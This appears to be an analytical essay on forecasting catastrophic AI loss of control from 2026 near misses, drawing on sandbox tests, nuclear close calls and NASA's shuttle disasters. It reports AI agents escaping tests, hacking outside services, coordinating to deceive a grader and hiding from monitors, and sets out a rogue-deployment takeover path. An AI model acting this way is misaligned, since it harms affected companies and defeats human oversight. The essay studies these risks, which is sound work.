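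One reason to think the improvement is largely real is that a difference in test awareness doesn't easily explain it. In a separate set of audits, Anthropic examined its models' internal activity and found that awareness of being tested shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 were about equally affected, yet Opus 5.5 misused outside material far less often in Siren, although the audits and Siren are different tests.

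cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, another LessWrong post, takes these percentages from Anthropic's own documentation. It objects that the company offers little or no estimate of how far awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behavior, or in which direction. This is a fair complaint, because a forecaster needs that number more than the 43%.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because they notice when they are being tested. According to 杨's report, Anthropic has not fully established the cause, though its researchers think training on boundaries helped.

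A comparison with a less artificial setting would help settle the matter, and a rough one exists for the older model, Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs of the UK institute's hacking exercise, which had real internet access. That is 21%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 36%, which is close to the model's 25.8% in Siren. The setups were very different, and the agreement may be a coincidence. No comparable figure from an incident is available for Mythos 5.2.

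For now, bad behavior in a test should count for more than good behavior. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, found that Mythos 5 often attacked people in simulated replays, even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They advise treating misbehavior as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behavior from a model that suspects a test is weaker evidence, because a safe model and a merely cautious one would both behave well.

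### Why old rates go stale

The rate-and-escalation model treats λ and p as fixed. That is tolerable for a reactor over a few years, but AI models and their uses change within months.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) divides the risk from agents into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. Better training and safeguards have steadily made failures less likely, but the potential damage has grown. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. It also says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding unexpected paths to a goal, often around restrictions nobody thought to write down.

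Improvement in one factor can therefore hide deterioration in another. Suppose a new model misbehaves a twelfth as often per task as the last one, people give it three times as many tasks, and each incident is five times as likely to become a catastrophe because the model has more access and skill. Reported incidents would fall by three-quarters, while the risk would rise to 3 × 5 ÷ 12, or 1.25 times what it was. These numbers are invented but not extreme.

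The escalation factor could also change suddenly rather than gradually. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in the company's current models, based partly on experience with earlier ones. It also lists as a limitation that relevant abilities and inclinations might change suddenly with scale. The more weight a forecaster gives to that possibility, the weaker the evidence from earlier models becomes.

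A model's abilities also affect the quality of the evidence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 describes it as among the best models the company has tested at controlling what appears in its written reasoning and at completing secret side tasks without detection. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If so, a year with few detected incidents is less reassuring than it would have been with an older model.

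One crude remedy is to give older experience less weight. A forecaster might halve the weight of every observation for each six months of its age, including both the near misses counted in n and the time counted in T. A record without a catastrophe then counts for at most about nine months of experience, however many years it covers. The choice of half-life is a judgment, and different barriers may need different half-lives because how quickly staff answer an alert probably changes more slowly than what a model can do.

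Changing an agent's instructions can make a measured rate out of date, even if the model stays the same. In Siren, removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed how often models reached outside by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A company that rewrites its standard instructions may need to measure the rate again.

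### The anthropic shadow

A more philosophical doubt is whether we can learn about risk from our own survival. A catastrophe that killed everyone would leave nobody to count it, so anyone who looks back on history finds that humanity has survived.

Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom developed this point in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). "Anthropic" here refers to reasoning about what observers can see, given that they must exist to see it, and not to the AI company. The paper is mainly about natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes.

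Suppose 100 planets each have a 50% chance of a disaster that leaves survivors only 10% of the time. On average, the disaster strikes 50 planets and leaves survivors on 5 of them, so 55 planets are still inhabited. People on 5 of those 55, or 9%, find a disaster in their past. Anyone who took 9% as the risk would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5.

In general, if P is the chance of the disaster and Q is the chance of surviving it, the factor is:

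(1 − P + P × Q) ÷ Q

As Q approaches zero, the factor grows without limit. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the historical record can't support confidence about disasters that nobody would survive.

The main reply to the anthropic shadow argument is that a forecaster who uses all the evidence has no bias left to correct. Suppose a disaster that nobody survives has either a 50% or a 1% chance of happening. Out of 100 planets, about 50 would still have inhabitants at the higher risk and 99 at the lower. Someone who learns that their planet has survived should therefore shift the odds toward the lower risk by a factor of about 2. Defenders of the anthropic shadow answer that observers on both kinds of planet are bound to find that they survived, so this finding can't favor either risk estimate.

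The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad makes that answer hard to accept. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all of them miss. The prisoner could not have observed any other result, but would still be right to suspect that they missed on purpose. Teruji Thomas makes a broadly similar argument in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024), which rejects the claim that unobservable histories create a selection bias like ordinary survivorship bias.

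I find the reply more convincing. The 9% in the planet example correctly describes what survivors find, and it is a biased estimate only if a forecaster treats survivors' records as a random sample of all planets. But the issue is not settled, because it depends on whether one's own existence counts as evidence, and philosophers have competing theories about that.

Counting survival as evidence matters more when the record is longer. In the rate-and-escalation model with uniform beliefs about p, refusing to count it raises the expected catastrophe rate after one year by roughly a factor of two, from 0.25 to 0.44 with no near misses and from 0.46 to 0.86 with ten. Over 80 years with very frequent near misses, the factor could approach 80, because the refusal discards most of the evidence in a long record.

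The dispute over whether survival counts as evidence hardly matters for the incidents of 2026. If they had a 1% chance in total of ending in human extinction, surviving them was 99% likely, so counting survival as evidence changes a forecast by only about 1% of its value. The anthropic shadow also applies only to disasters that leave no survivors, while catastrophic loss of control, as defined here, includes disasters with many survivors, who would know what had happened. Reruns and drills measure barriers directly, and their results don't depend on the observers' history.

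### Sixty close calls with nuclear weapons

Nuclear war is the closest thing to a worked example, because there have been many near misses but no nuclear war since 1945, and it is very uncertain how close each incident came to war.

On November 9, 1979, computers at the US air defense command displayed a large Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and the alert ended within minutes. People still disagree about whether the false warning matters more than the check that caught it.

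Carl Lundgren's *What Are the Odds?* (2013) used Bayesian statistics and the historical record to estimate the chance of nuclear war by three paths: a crisis that leads directly to nuclear war, an accident or misperception, and a conventional war that escalates. The total was roughly 60% for the first 66 years of the nuclear age, or about 1.4% a year if spread evenly.

The absence of war doesn't refute an estimate that war was 60% likely, because events with a 60% chance fail to happen 40% of the time. It is evidence for a lower rate, though not strong evidence. It favors a rate that made war 10% likely over one that made it 60% likely by 90 to 40, or a little over 2 to 1.

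Seth Baum, Robert de Neufville and Anthony Barrett took a more detailed approach in *A Model for the Probability of Nuclear War* (2018). They set out 14 connected scenarios, which differ in whether a state intends to strike first, whether a crisis or conventional war comes beforehand, and whether there is a false alarm. They also collected 60 historical incidents that might have threatened to turn into nuclear war, as a first step toward estimating its probability.

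The simple model gives rough estimates from those 60 incidents and about 73 years without nuclear war, with α and β set to 1. A forecaster with uniform beliefs about escalation gets an expected 1.3 wars per 100 years. A forecaster with solid reason to think that 1 incident in 100 escalates gets 0.5, and one with equally solid reason to think it is 1 in 1,000, using Beta(1, 999), gets 0.08. All three use the same list of incidents, so the 17-fold spread comes entirely from their beliefs about the barriers.

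Historians of these events argue about those beliefs. Bruno Tertrais re-examined the best-known close calls in *"On the Brink"—Really?* (2017) and concluded that the world had not come as near to nuclear war as people often suppose. He mostly sees caution and safeguards that worked where others see luck. The Chatham House report *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), by Patricia Lewis and colleagues, had argued nearly the opposite, stressing how often the outcome depended on individuals' judgment.

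The scenarios in Baum and colleagues' model suggest making the argument more precise by letting p vary with the level of tension, instead of using a single value for all 60 incidents. Officers have good reason to doubt their screens when a false alarm comes in a calm month, but the same alarm during a confrontation might seem to confirm what they already fear. Sixty harmless endings, most of them in calmer times, would therefore be weak evidence of how an alarm at the height of a crisis would end.

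Secrecy also makes the list incomplete, and the effect again depends on what the forecaster knows. If there were really 120 incidents, the forecaster with uniform beliefs would still estimate about 1.3 wars per 100 years, but the one with solid reason to expect 1 escalation per 100 incidents would have to raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.7.

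## What forecasters and laboratories concluded from the 2026 incidents

Many people said the 2026 incidents changed their minds about AI risk, but few published comparable numbers. A reported change of view is most useful to forecasters when it includes the outcome, the probability before and after, and the evidence behind the change.

In *Import AI 471*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that his worry about humans losing a conflict with machines "just went up a lot", though he didn't give a number. He attributed the change to how well the agents that attacked Hugging Face communicated and how willing they were to sacrifice their own results for the group.

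The evidence that the agents were selfless is weaker than it sounds. According to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Ajeya Cotra*, an interview with one of the attack's three outside investigators, agents that took on risky experiments often believed the grader would fail them anyway, so they had little to lose. The agent that thought of one such experiment backed out when its turn came, because it estimated a more than 10% chance of spoiling its run. Another agent did give up time it wanted to keep, after a coordinating agent pressed it to honor a promise. Clark's point about coordination is better supported, since hundreds of agents worked together within days, whatever their reasons.

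An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, comes closer to a usable update. Its author had put "p(doom)", a loose term for the probability that AI leads to disaster, at 5% to 15%, mostly on gut feeling. After the attack, the author called serious loss of control the default path unless society responds, but thought the world would more likely than not avoid it. This implies a probability below 50%, which can't be compared with the earlier figure because "doom" and "serious loss of control" are different outcomes. The author attributes part of the change to the vividness of the incident. Vividness isn't evidence, but it can make people take seriously an argument they had accepted only in theory.

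### "More than 50% of the way"

Ajeya Cotra, the investigator in that interview, wrote in late August that the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", a line that Clark quotes. She was comparing it with the typical publicly known cheating of six months earlier, in which a single agent edited a test to make it pass or opened an answer file it wasn't supposed to see. In July, more than a thousand agents ran shared research projects to deceive a grader, and the projects continued after individual agents finished their runs.

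Cotra soon explained how a later incident could end in complete loss of control. In this scenario, a group of agents starts running on an AI company's computers without anyone there knowing, which is called a rogue deployment. The group weakens the monitoring that might find it and recruits newer models as the company trains them. Meanwhile, staff increasingly hand over work to AI, until the group in effect controls the company. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on the same systems.

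Her six-month forecast covers only the start of this path. She expects that agents will probably be able to set up a rogue deployment by about the end of February 2027, which is a much weaker claim than a takeover by that date. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, she said that a rogue deployment might already be possible and, if not, was quite likely to be within six months unless companies dramatically improved their security. The agents her team studied seem to have lacked the permissions to start new agents, but those that gained administrator access at OpenAI on July 19 may have had them.

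"More than 50% of the way" describes how severe the attack was, but it is easy to misread as a probability. Suppose a path to catastrophe has five steps and an incident completes three of them, which puts it 60% of the way. If each of the last two steps has a 50% chance of being completed, the chance of catastrophe is 25%. If each has a 1% chance, the chance of catastrophe is 0.01%, even though the incident is still 60% of the way there.

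How close the July attack came to a catastrophe depends on what is measured. It barely approached one in the harm it caused, but it may have come much closer in how well the agents cooperated against their instructions. The Institute for Security and Technology rated the attack Level 2 of 5, but nobody has shown that the levels are evenly spaced.

Cotra's argument is stronger as a claim about speed. If agents went from editing tests to organized research on cheating in six months, another jump of that size could produce agents that try hard to stay hidden. However, she was comparing publicly documented cases, so some of the apparent jump may reflect when incidents were disclosed. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the careers advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists earlier breakouts that became public only in September. In May and June, OpenAI agents made about 17,000 edits to a German programming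 wiki and used it as a message board. OpenAI also confirmed an attack on RubyGems, a software service, that took place two months before the one on Hugging Face. The behavior may therefore have developed more gradually than it seemed to in August.

The July agents showed little interest in people, which Cotra calls perhaps the most important mitigating factor. They seldom thought about deceiving human overseers, and the group that gained administrator access on July 19 acted so conspicuously that OpenAI's security staff noticed and quickly shut it down. Cotra doubts that this lack of interest would last. She thinks that if the paper the agents read about their test had described human reviewers instead of an automated grader, they would probably have planned around the reviewers.

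### A failure of containment

Security specialists often saw the incidents as a more familiar problem. McKerchar, who works for the security company Sophos, described the Hugging Face attack in *When AI doesn't know the target is real* as "more of a containment story than an attacker story", and he applied the same reading to Anthropic's first three incidents. He pointed out that Claude got into real systems through weak passwords, reused credentials and pages that required no login. Defenses that stop a human intruder would have stopped Claude too, so he saw no reason to change the standard security advice.

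The Institute for Security and Technology's analysis somewhat supports this reading. The institute found three conditions common to the incidents it examined: developers had turned off some safeguards, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. A company can change all three. The institute also thought the agents were pursuing their immediate task and had no broader goal.

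McKerchar was writing at the end of July, and he took some comfort from the newest Claude model, which had stopped on its own. Anthropic's later reruns suggest that the model stopped largely by luck. By the end of August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blamed its models' reasoning and recklessness as well as its own security. The view that the incidents were containment failures fits the British test least well, because the institute running it had deliberately given the agents internet access.

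McKerchar writes that guardrails and alignment have become practical security concerns and that companies should use them as an extra layer of defense.

A failure of containment does not imply a low risk either. Security staff have known for decades how to prevent weak passwords and reused credentials, and the agents still found plenty of both. Someone who thinks that good containment would stop almost any agent, but that companies will keep getting it wrong, could reasonably forecast a high probability of catastrophe. The containment reading lowers a forecast only if companies make the repairs and keep them working.

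### People who had expected it

Dwarkesh Patel told Cotra in an interview that people in her field, AI safety, had seemed fairly calm because they had already allowed for something like this. That is reasonable as a response only to the fact that agents broke out of a test, since people should change their forecasts little when they see evidence they already expected.

It is hard to check what people expected before the attack. In online arguments about it, one person who called it easy to predict admitted to having recorded no prediction, and pointed instead to earlier signs such as METR's report a month earlier that GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated at a record rate. Those signs made an incident more likely, but they gave no indication that 1,200 agents would share a message board. Cotra, who has worked on AI safety for years, wrote that the attack was far more severe than she had expected. She had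 assumed that a few agents had escaped separately and were looking for answers to their tasks, and the details changed her view.

In *The Dress Rehearsal of AI Killing Us All*, Pueyo notes that people who fear AI takeover had predicted that an AI would try to escape a sandbox and succeed. He therefore considers their other predictions more likely now, including that agents will copy themselves across the internet and try to neutralize humans. The escape is weak evidence for those predictions, because a security engineer who expects badly sealed tests to leak would have predicted it too. The fact that agents continued after recognizing the harm to a real company is better evidence.

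### Can a warning shot lower the risk?

A frightening incident might make catastrophe less likely if it prompts people to act. A LessWrong post, *Anthropic isn't talking in that much detail in public*, calls it "highly fortunate" that OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, because otherwise nobody outside OpenAI would have learned about the failures there.

The forecast could fall after an incident, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if society does little and 5% if it responds strongly, and a forecaster puts the chance of a strong response at 30%. The overall risk is 15.5%. An incident then persuades the forecaster that the risk without a strong response is 25%, but also raises the chance of a strong response to 60%. The overall risk falls to 13%, even though the technology looks more dangerous. If the incident had raised the chance of a strong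 response only to 40%, the overall risk would have risen to 17%.

80,000 Hours lists four responses to the incidents: an open letter from 1,386 employees of AI companies, investigations in Congress, a bill to ban superintelligence, and OpenAI's decision to keep its largest planned training run on hold. More than 100 companies also signed a pledge on defense against AI-driven cyberattacks, but it contains no binding commitments. Letters and bills are weak evidence of a strong response. A paused training run is somewhat better evidence, as long as the pause leads to safer training.

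A forecaster who already expected warning shots to provoke action should lower their risk estimate only if the reaction is stronger than expected. In the Effective Altruism Forum essay, the writer had been relatively relaxed partly because they expected society to react. They still expect it to, but they used to imagine a reaction over five to ten years and now fear that catastrophe could come within two, before any law takes effect.

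The response to the incidents could also do harm. In the interview, Cotra worries about pressure to stop testing models' hacking abilities. Stopping the tests would leave the danger in place and make it harder to see. She has also heard people in Washington suggest punishing models for misbehaving, but training that penalizes only the cheating that monitors catch could teach a model to hide its cheating. She thinks what happened may be the clearest warning anyone gets, because the next agents may have more reason to hide from people and less reason to attack an outside company that will report it.

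### Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low"

The clearest change that an organization attributed to the incidents was in Anthropic's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models. In June, Anthropic (2026) rated this risk "very low" in its system card for Mythos 5. Another system card, dated July 24, the day the company identified its first three incidents, still relied on a "very low" rating. Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents, and Anthropic said in September that the change reflected its "increased uncertainty" after them.

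Greater uncertainty alone can raise a probability estimate. Suppose a company was sure that the risk was 1 in 1,000. After an incident, it still thinks that figure is 90% likely to be right, but sees a 10% chance that the true risk is 1 in 20. Its overall estimate should rise about sixfold, to 0.6%, although its best guess has not changed. These numbers are invented because Anthropic has not published probabilities for its labels. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether a change from "very low" to "low" means that the risk doubled or that it rose a hundredfold.

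Anthropic explains the rating in its August risk report. It claims that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. It considers misalignment that appears only in certain situations more plausible, and relies partly on monitoring and other safeguards to limit the harm. The incidents are probably most relevant to this kind of misalignment, since the models misbehaved under a particular combination of difficult tasks and unclear surroundings. The report lists as a limitation that such misalignment could be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

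In November, Anthropic kept the rating at "low" for Mythos 5.2 rather than returning it to "very low". This was sensible. The model did much better in sandbox tests, but it was also more aware of being tested, which makes those results harder to trust.

In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) "tentatively" agreed with the rating. He also called such ratings ultimately "a function of vibes", because Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes a judgment without a clear rule connecting the two. Outside review has been only a partial check. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the August report, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing.

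### What moved the autumn timelines

Several forecasters changed their views sharply in the autumn, but the incidents may not be the reason. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will reach certain abilities, published updates before and after the main disclosures about the attack. On August 16, almost four weeks after OpenAI admitted its role, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become only slightly shorter. They based the update on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

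The large change in forecasts came on November 10. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now all think that, unless companies deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring an AI researcher so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on a team of the best human researchers with no AI. Even Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest, had previously given it only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

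Lifland and colleagues name METR's estimate of how fast research was moving at Anthropic as their biggest single source of evidence. METR thought the company was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7-fold. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speedup that large by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. The methods they list extrapolate research skill, productivity and automation, and none uses incident counts.

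In November, the forecasting group Sentinel also moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, a news report on experts' shorter timelines, Croxton (2026) likewise points to AI speeding up research.

These forecasts are about what AI will be able to do. Neither gives a probability of catastrophic loss of control, but both are relevant to estimating it. If capable AI arrives three years sooner, more of the risk falls before any given date, and companies have less time to strengthen their barriers. The estimated probability of a catastrophe by 2030 could therefore rise a lot while the estimate for 2100 hardly changes.

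Judging a company by its pace of research can also give a different result from judging it by the incidents. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Mowshowitz accepts the "low" misalignment rating for Mythos 5.2 but disputes Anthropic's decision that the model had not crossed a research threshold.

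### Reading a before-and-after number

80,000 Hours cites a YouGov poll of September 14 in which half of Americans were concerned that AI would end the human race. A single poll can't show whether the incidents changed anyone's mind, and people can be concerned about an outcome they think is improbable.

To isolate the effect of the incidents, researchers would have to ask the same people the same survey or forecasting question, with the same wording and deadline, before July 21 and again afterward. A second round in early August would capture the reaction to the first disclosures, and a round in September would capture the reaction to the message board and the full investigation. By November, the effect of the incidents would be hard to separate from that of the news about faster research.

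If nothing else changes, the estimated chance of a catastrophe before a fixed deadline should fall as time passes without one. Suppose forecasters in mid-2026 gave a 10% chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030, spread evenly over time. If nothing changed their minds, they should have lowered their estimate to about 9% by the end of 2026, because half a year of risk would have passed. Forecasters who still answered 10% would have become slightly more worried.

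### Facts, barriers and prior beliefs

Some of the disagreements are about facts that an investigation could settle. Cotra believes the July agents would have tried to deceive people if they had expected people to check their work. Researchers could test this by rerunning the agents with altered information about the grading, but most of the attacking agents ran on a model that OpenAI has withdrawn. There is also no independent account of what the agents could do after they gained administrator access on July 19, so outsiders can't tell how close the agents were to launching agents of their own.

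McKerchar and Cotra differ more about barriers. Both think companies need much better security, but McKerchar expects familiar defenses to work against agents as they do against people, while Cotra doubts that staff would notice a hidden group of agents among the huge number they run on purpose. Drills with planted rogue agents would give some evidence on this, but they can't test another barrier, which is whether governments act in time.

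Prior beliefs explain much of the remaining disagreement. Patel found the attack as alarming as Cotra did, but he thinks AI may not start to improve itself at full speed until the 2030s, while Lifland and colleagues expect this in 2027. Someone with Patel's timeline could accept every finding about the attack and still give a much lower probability of catastrophe by 2030. Another investigation of the July attack would do little to close that gap, because the disagreement is about how fast AI research will go.

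## How organizations get used to near misses, and what counters it

The people who run a hazardous system see more near misses than anyone else, and they can get so used to them that they stop treating them as warnings. The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, in which a group comes to accept departures from its own safety standards because nothing bad has followed. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (Vaughan, 2015), first published in 1996, traces the process through the years before NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger.

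### Challenger's O-rings

Challenger broke apart soon after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its rocket boosters. Each joint had two rubber O-rings to seal it, a primary and a backup, and under the original design gas should not have damaged either.

On an early flight, gas eroded a ring. Engineers studied the damage, concluded that the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle keep flying. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), which compared NASA's second shuttle disaster with the first, considers this kind of decision a turning point. Erosion had violated the design, but engineers now treated it as a known condition that they had analyzed. When it happened again, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted.

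Then the damage got worse. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the new amount of damage became part of the engineers' "experience base", which they used as evidence of a safety margin. So the limit on acceptable damage rose with the damage. NASA had no formula for this, but suppose a rule accepted anything up to 20% worse than the worst damage so far. No single step would look reckless, yet after ten steps the rule would accept about six times the original damage.

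Repairs added to NASA's confidence. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* describes how engineers used heat-resistant putty as an extra sealant in the joint. The shuttle kept coming back, so NASA came to view the problem as an acceptable risk. NASA also downgraded the joint from "Criticality 1" to a category for parts with a backup, and closed the problem in its tracking system the month before Challenger's last launch.

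The clearest warning came in January 1985, a year before the disaster, when a shuttle launched after three nights of record cold on the pad. After the flight, engineers found that gas had eroded a primary ring and reached the backup, which meant that the joint had nearly failed. They realized they needed data on how cold affected the rings, but the tests stayed a low priority because the primary ring's erosion was within the range they had seen before, the backup was undamaged, and such cold seemed unlikely to return to Florida.

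In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains why the warnings had so little effect at the time. Flights with damage alternated with flights that had less or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Unusually bad damage occurred in unusual circumstances, so it was easy to dismiss as a one-off. Once erosion became frequent, it looked routine. Senior managers knew about it, but at every level of review they depended on the project engineers' analysis. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy" because the organization's structure hid how serious the problem was, even though nobody was concealing it.

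On the evening before the launch, with more extreme cold forecast, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, recommended a delay. Thirty-four people in three locations discussed this by phone for two and a half hours. NASA's managers asked the engineers to prove that the flight was unsafe, although engineers normally had to prove that a flight was safe. They couldn't, because nobody had done the tests. Thiokol's managers then held a vote without the engineers and withdrew the recommendation.

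Psych Safety's summary of Vaughan's book *The Challenger Launch Decision* stresses that she found no broken rules and nobody who knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. People followed NASA's norms, which had shifted. In an interview for Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan said NASA "continually expanded the bounds of acceptable risk".

### Columbia's foam

The shuttle flew 87 more missions without a major accident. In January 2003, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds into the flight and struck the wing. Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing another seven astronauts.

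Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10% of the flights for which NASA had visible evidence. NASA had expected some damage to the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles since before the first flight and had budgeted for replacing them, so foam strikes looked like a maintenance expense. NASA classed new strikes as "in-family", meaning within its experience.

Two launches before Columbia's last, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster. Managers gave this strike a lower status than earlier ones of the same type. They allowed until after the next launch for a solution, then extended the deadline until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for pictures of the wing. Managers told them to demonstrate a "mandatory need" without explaining how, although the pictures were the evidence the engineers lacked.

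After Challenger, NASA improved its tracking of anomalies, let engineers take part in every level of launch reviews and created a safety office at headquarters. But as Vaughan explains, the new office had no direct authority over the safety staff at NASA's centers, whose funding still came from the activities they were checking. Budget cuts and outsourcing later undid some of the other reforms.

### Deviance or learning?

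The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Challenger inquiry, compared launching shuttles with known problems to playing Russian roulette. The Columbia board objected that the comparison is possible only in hindsight. Someone who plays Russian roulette knows that the next shot may kill, whereas NASA's managers thought they had good reasons to consider each launch safe.

Hindsight is also a problem for Vaughan's theory. The shuttle was an experimental vehicle whose engineers expected many anomalies on every mission, but investigators looked hardest at the two that destroyed shuttles. If NASA analyzed and accepted 100 kinds of anomaly (an invented number) and only those two proved harmful, its process was right 98 times. A history of accepted anomalies is therefore weak evidence of danger on its own. *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) points out that Vaughan largely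 wrote the Columbia board's chapter comparing the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her adds less support than it seems to.

Deviance is also hard to tell from learning. An engineer who sees a joint survive damage has learned something about the joint, and by Bayes' rule a safe flight should lower the estimated risk. But the safe flights alone never justified much confidence. After 24 successes, someone who started with no idea of the risk and only counted flights would have put the chance of losing Challenger on its last launch at 1 in 26. The same method gives 1 in 57 for Columbia, after 111 successes and one loss. NASA's belief that the risk was lower had to come from engineering analysis, which the board found incomplete in both cases. Engineers knew what was happening to the rings and the foam but never understood why.

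Learning probably differs from deviance in whether anyone has tested the explanation in a way that could have proved it wrong. NASA's engineers had a hypothesis about cold in 1985 but put off testing it. People may be right to lower their estimate of the danger, but if they also loosen the safety limit, they remove the check that would have caught a mistake in the estimate.

### Credit for being lucky

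Experiments suggest that people give too much credit for lucky escapes. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) reports how students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and the ratings after a failure differed significantly from both.

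In a second set of studies, people who knew about a near miss chose a riskier option than people who didn't. Some of this difference could be sensible updating. For example, someone who thinks the chance of failure is equally likely to be 10% or 50% should lower their estimate from 30% to 24% after one attempt without a failure. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation, but their analysis suggests people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure.

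This makes complacency hard to detect in a survey. In September, a laboratory's staff might give the same probability of an escape as they did in March, but approve tests that they would have refused in March. Their decisions would be a better sign of complacency than their forecasts.

Tinsley and colleagues found that the effect also depends on how people interpret the near miss. In *Close encounters*, Dillon gives the example of a hurricane that weakens just before it reaches a city. People can take this as evidence that the city is resilient ("it held") or vulnerable ("it almost failed"), and those who see resilience are less likely to prepare for the next storm.

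According to AIHA's *Interpreting Near Misses*, an article for workplace safety specialists, an alarming account of a near miss brings people's precautions back to about the level of those who heard of no near miss. A vivid incident report may therefore stop a laboratory from relaxing its precautions without making it any more careful than before.

Heinrich, Seifert and Then (Timo Heinrich, not the author of the accident triangle) cite evidence from real decisions too, field data from 1978 suggesting that people who escaped flood damage by luck were more willing to let their insurance lapse. But an engineering team with logs and time to discuss them may behave differently from a homeowner or a participant in an experiment. Dillon describes the effect of near misses on group decisions as a subject for further research.

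The experiments concern disasters that chance prevented. But if a barrier stopped an agent exactly as its designers intended, some extra confidence in that barrier is reasonable.

### Signs of normalization at AI companies

The security researcher Johann Rehberger applied Vaughan's idea to AI in December 2025, before the year's break-ins. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, published on Embrace The Red, he notes that language models don't reliably follow instructions and that attackers can influence them through what they read. Companies still let agents take important actions based on a model's output. This usually goes well, so they relax their checks or drop human review, and temporary shortcuts become normal. Rehberger points to agents that have formatted hard drives and wiped a production database, and to companies that sell agents while warning customers that the agents might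 compromise their computers.

Companies under pressure to release products quickly could easily drift in this way. But showing that one has would require following its standards over several years, as Vaughan did with NASA. A company that has always sold risky agents with a warning hasn't drifted, though it may be reckless. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, a short comment on the essay, Willison (2025) describes the concept as getting away with ignoring safety protocols or relaxing standards. This is looser than Vaughan's account, in which people followed the protocols.

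OpenAI's record before the attack on Hugging Face is closer to what Vaughan studied. Agents misused the same package service in May, in June and again in early July. Staff noticed each time, and the testing continued or soon resumed. But NASA formally reviewed the O-ring erosion and recorded why it considered the risk acceptable, while OpenAI's published account describes leaders who did not understand what the agents' messages meant. A failure to get usable information to the right people would explain the continued testing at least as well as a growing tolerance for misbehavior.

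Familiarity may also have contributed to the incidents at Anthropic. In August the company blamed them partly on biased reasoning and recklessness, and noted that it had described both in earlier system cards. So it knew about these tendencies while running hacking tests that, by its own account, relied largely on a single layer of defense. Disclosing a known problem is better than hiding it, but it can make people feel that they have dealt with the problem.

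Anthropic uses automated monitors to find training tasks that reward cheating or are impossible to complete honestly. In a smaller but more telling example from the same account, human reviewers dismissed some of the monitors' warnings as false positives, and the faulty tasks stayed in training longer than they should have. The company suspects that such faults contributed to the summer's incidents. The dismissed warnings closely resemble what Vaughan describes as routine signals.

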